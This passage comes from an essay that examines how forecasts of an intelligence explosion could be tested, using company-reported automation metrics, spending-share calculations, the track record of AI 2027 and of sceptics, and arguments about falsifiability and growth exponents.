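SpaceX could meet the 2035 deadline by flying about twice as often as in its record year. It would then have to fly ten times as often to meet the next deadline, so success in 2035 would be weak evidence that it could complete the full constellation. Elon Musk's target of 30 flights a day by 2030, or about 11,000 a year, offers a much earlier test.

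Forecasts of a Dyson swarm have no such dates. Armstrong and Sandberg allow millennia for the necessary automation, so their forecast can't fail in anyone's lifetime. The earliest test would be whether someone can build a factory that copies itself from raw materials, which is an early step in their plan. The most useful measurement would be how long the factory takes to copy itself, since their whole schedule depends on that time.

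### What AI companies report about themselves

Anthropic has a suitable test. It looks for a sustained acceleration of AI progress that is at least twofold and results from AI rather than from more people or chips. In September 2026 it had not found one. METR later found that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, which is close to the threshold. If the figure passes 2, the argument will be about the cause, and outsiders have very little of the evidence needed to judge that.

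Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. By that index, the share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. This is a very rapid change, but it doesn't imply that research has become twice as fast. If the shares represent time and the tasks are done one after another, Amdahl's law implies that research would go only 1.35 times as fast even if Claude did its 26% instantly. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a change of rating model could also move the index.

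*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites another Anthropic result, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's comparison of research decisions made by people and by Claude. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. This is at odds with the poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found in longer projects, though making one good decision may be much easier than directing six days of research. Favaro and Clark also report that the lines of code merged per engineer each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This is a much weaker measure of progress, since a longer program isn't necessarily better.

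OpenAI's results show why a test should name its statistic beforehand. Ramez Naam reads them as nearly flat, based on the slow growth of the 80% horizon, but the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose sharply. Both findings can be true because they cover different periods and levels of reliability, so a commentator can choose either one after seeing the data. OpenAI also selects the tasks. If its staff began giving agents harder work as the agents improved, the success rate would understate progress.

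In all these cases the company measures itself. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that companies will probably publish strong benchmark results and may omit weak ones. But the direction of the bias isn't always obvious, because evidence that people still add a lot to an AI's work could undermine a company's marketing, while evidence that AI does better alone could alarm the public. Benchmark questions can also leak into training data, scores depend on the software around the model, and good models soon reach the top of the scale.

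### The data researchers ask for

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* identifies three main gaps in the public evidence: how fast algorithms improve inside AI companies, how those companies divide their research spending, and how much AI itself contributes, such as its share of technical advances. The division of spending sounds like an accounting detail, but it can change the answer considerably. The paper calculates the growth of research effort as

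g = S₁g₁ + S₂g₂ + S₃g₃

where the three inputs are staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI researchers. Each S is an input's share of spending and each g is its continuous growth rate. Suppose the first two inputs triple every year, a rate of 1.1. The 100-fold rise in six months that OpenAI reported for its internal coding agents is a rate of 9.2 a year.

No company has published the share of spending that AI researchers take. If the share is 1%, total research effort grows at a rate of about 1.2, and if it is 10%, at 1.9. With algorithms still tripling in efficiency each year, the return to research would be 0.93 or 0.58, respectively. For acceleration to sustain itself, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would then have to add 17% or 27% to research effort, instead of the 15% calculated earlier.

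Ord's proposal that companies report their generation times is simpler. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, covering both oversight and the pace of research. The table lists some of the requests most relevant to the forecast.

| Data | Requested by | What it would help to test |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | How fast algorithms are improving |
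| Research spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers | *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | The return to research |
| Randomised trials of how much a more capable model adds to productivity | *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Whether better AI speeds up research |
| Length of each training round | Ord | Whether rounds are getting shorter |
| How researchers divide their time, from time-tracking software | Chan and colleagues | Which work AI has taken over |
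| Number of researchers, and computing power as a share of research spending | Chan and colleagues | Whether AI is replacing staff |
| Defects in AI-written code and analyses, by amount of human review | Chan and colleagues | Whether fast work is also usable |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. Headcount can fall because a company runs short of money, and computing power's share of spending can rise because chips get more expensive. A fall in headcount combined with steady or faster progress would be harder to explain without automation.

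Some of the data are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect part of them in confidence and possibly publish only industry-wide totals. They also suggest that independent organisations estimate headcount and computing power from public sources. Industry totals would hide differences between companies but would be enough to check whether AI progress as a whole was accelerating.

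### The record of both sides

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, made enough dated predictions for them to grade it. They estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and found a higher figure for 2026. At 65% of the pace, an event that the scenario placed two years after publication would take just over three.

This is a respectable score for such an aggressive forecast, even allowing for its creators having done the grading. It is much weaker evidence for the mechanism, because someone who expected existing trends to continue without an explosion could have made many of the same predictions for 2025. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the scenario depends on very strong coding agents maturing into research agents with a better understanding of experiments. It differs from rival accounts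 mostly in what happens after that.

Experts have often erred in the other direction, by underestimating AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, asked professional forecasters how AI would do by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. They expected a score of about 13%, but the best model reached 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. This record is a good reason to doubt claims that AI will fail a particular benchmark for years. It is weaker evidence about self-improvement, because people can also raise benchmark scores by spending more on training.

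Claims about limits have a mixed record too. People have often predicted the end of progress in chips too early, as with optical lithography, though some limits were real, such as the one on processor clock speeds. Most of the failed predictions assumed that engineers would keep using one technique, but engineers found another. No chip has broken a physical law, so these failures are no reason to doubt the Landauer limit or the speed of light.

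Sceptics should have to state their tests too. Tim Dettmers claimed in December 2025 that chips would no longer improve meaningfully. If energy efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, NVIDIA's main AI chip in 2029 should perform about 2.2 times as many 8-bit operations per joule as Rubin. A ratio below 1.2 would support Dettmers's claim, and a ratio of 2 would refute it. Using 8-bit operations for both chips stops either side from counting a switch to shorter numbers as progress.

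### Whether the forecast can be refuted at all

The intelligence explosion is open to the charge of being unfalsifiable because, when a predicted date passes, believers can choose a later one and keep the argument, as happened with Good's date. El Louadi comes close to making this charge when he says that observable harms from AI, such as job losses, meet the standard of falsifiability and contrasts them with superintelligence. But he also claims that the record refutes the central mechanism of Good's argument. A claim that the record can refute is falsifiable, so both criticisms can't be true of the same claim.

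His evidence doesn't refute the mechanism. For most of the sixty years, no AI could contribute much to AI research, so both believers and sceptics would have expected no explosion. He also presents a smooth curve of falling error as evidence that AI progress has had no turning point, but he calculated the curve from the growth of training compute and an existing formula relating compute to error. It would therefore look smooth whatever AI contributed to research.

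El Louadi also observes that annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. Rising spending is also a poor test of El Louadi's expectation that each improvement will take less effort if AI automates its own development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that a company whose research had become more productive would have reason to spend more on it.

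Researchers can now estimate the parameters on which an explosion depends, which is the best reply to the charge. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) propose measuring how the rate of improvement changes as capability rises. This amounts to estimating the exponent, which they call p, in the growth equation used earlier. An estimate of p reliably below 1 would count against the forecast.

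The value of p depends on how the benchmark scores are scaled, though Jafari and colleagues claim it doesn't. Suppose a score starts at 1 and grows exponentially, so p is 1. If the testers add 10 points to every score, p at the start becomes 11, even though the AI hasn't changed. The test works only if everyone agrees on the scale beforehand. Jafari and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate with a second, entirely separate set of benchmarks, which is a useful safeguard.

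Burtsev suggests measuring capability on a more natural scale, by the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard at fixed prices. He would then estimate the three quantities that make up his reproduction number. The speed of progress can't replace these estimates, because a self-amplifying process can start too slowly to notice on a chart. In his model, if the reproduction number is 1.1, the delay is six months, and gains would otherwise fade at a continuous rate of 1 a year, the effect of an added improvement takes about 11 years to double.

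Present measurements of AI are also too noisy to distinguish reliably between an exponent of 0.95 and one of 1.05, though only the second leads to infinite capability in finite time. As capability rises tenfold, the percentage growth rate falls by 11% with the first exponent and rises by 12% with the second.

Even perfect measurements could not determine how capability will grow in the long run, because they cover only the levels reached so far. Suppose capability has risen from 1 to 100 in 0.99 years, and its growth rate has always equalled the square of capability. If this pattern continues, capability becomes infinite 0.01 years later. If the growth rate instead becomes 100 times capability from that point on, growth is exponential and capability never becomes infinite. Both outcomes are consistent with all the measurements so far. Similarly, a company whose training rounds have shrunk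 from twelve months to six and then to three may have just reached the shortest round possible.

Ord therefore treats a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He also recommends tracking how the exponent changes and how far generation times can fall. A forecast of a finite gain avoids the problem because it involves no claim about levels nobody has reached. Once AI had taken over the research, twelve months of published measurements could refute a forecast of five orders of magnitude in a year.
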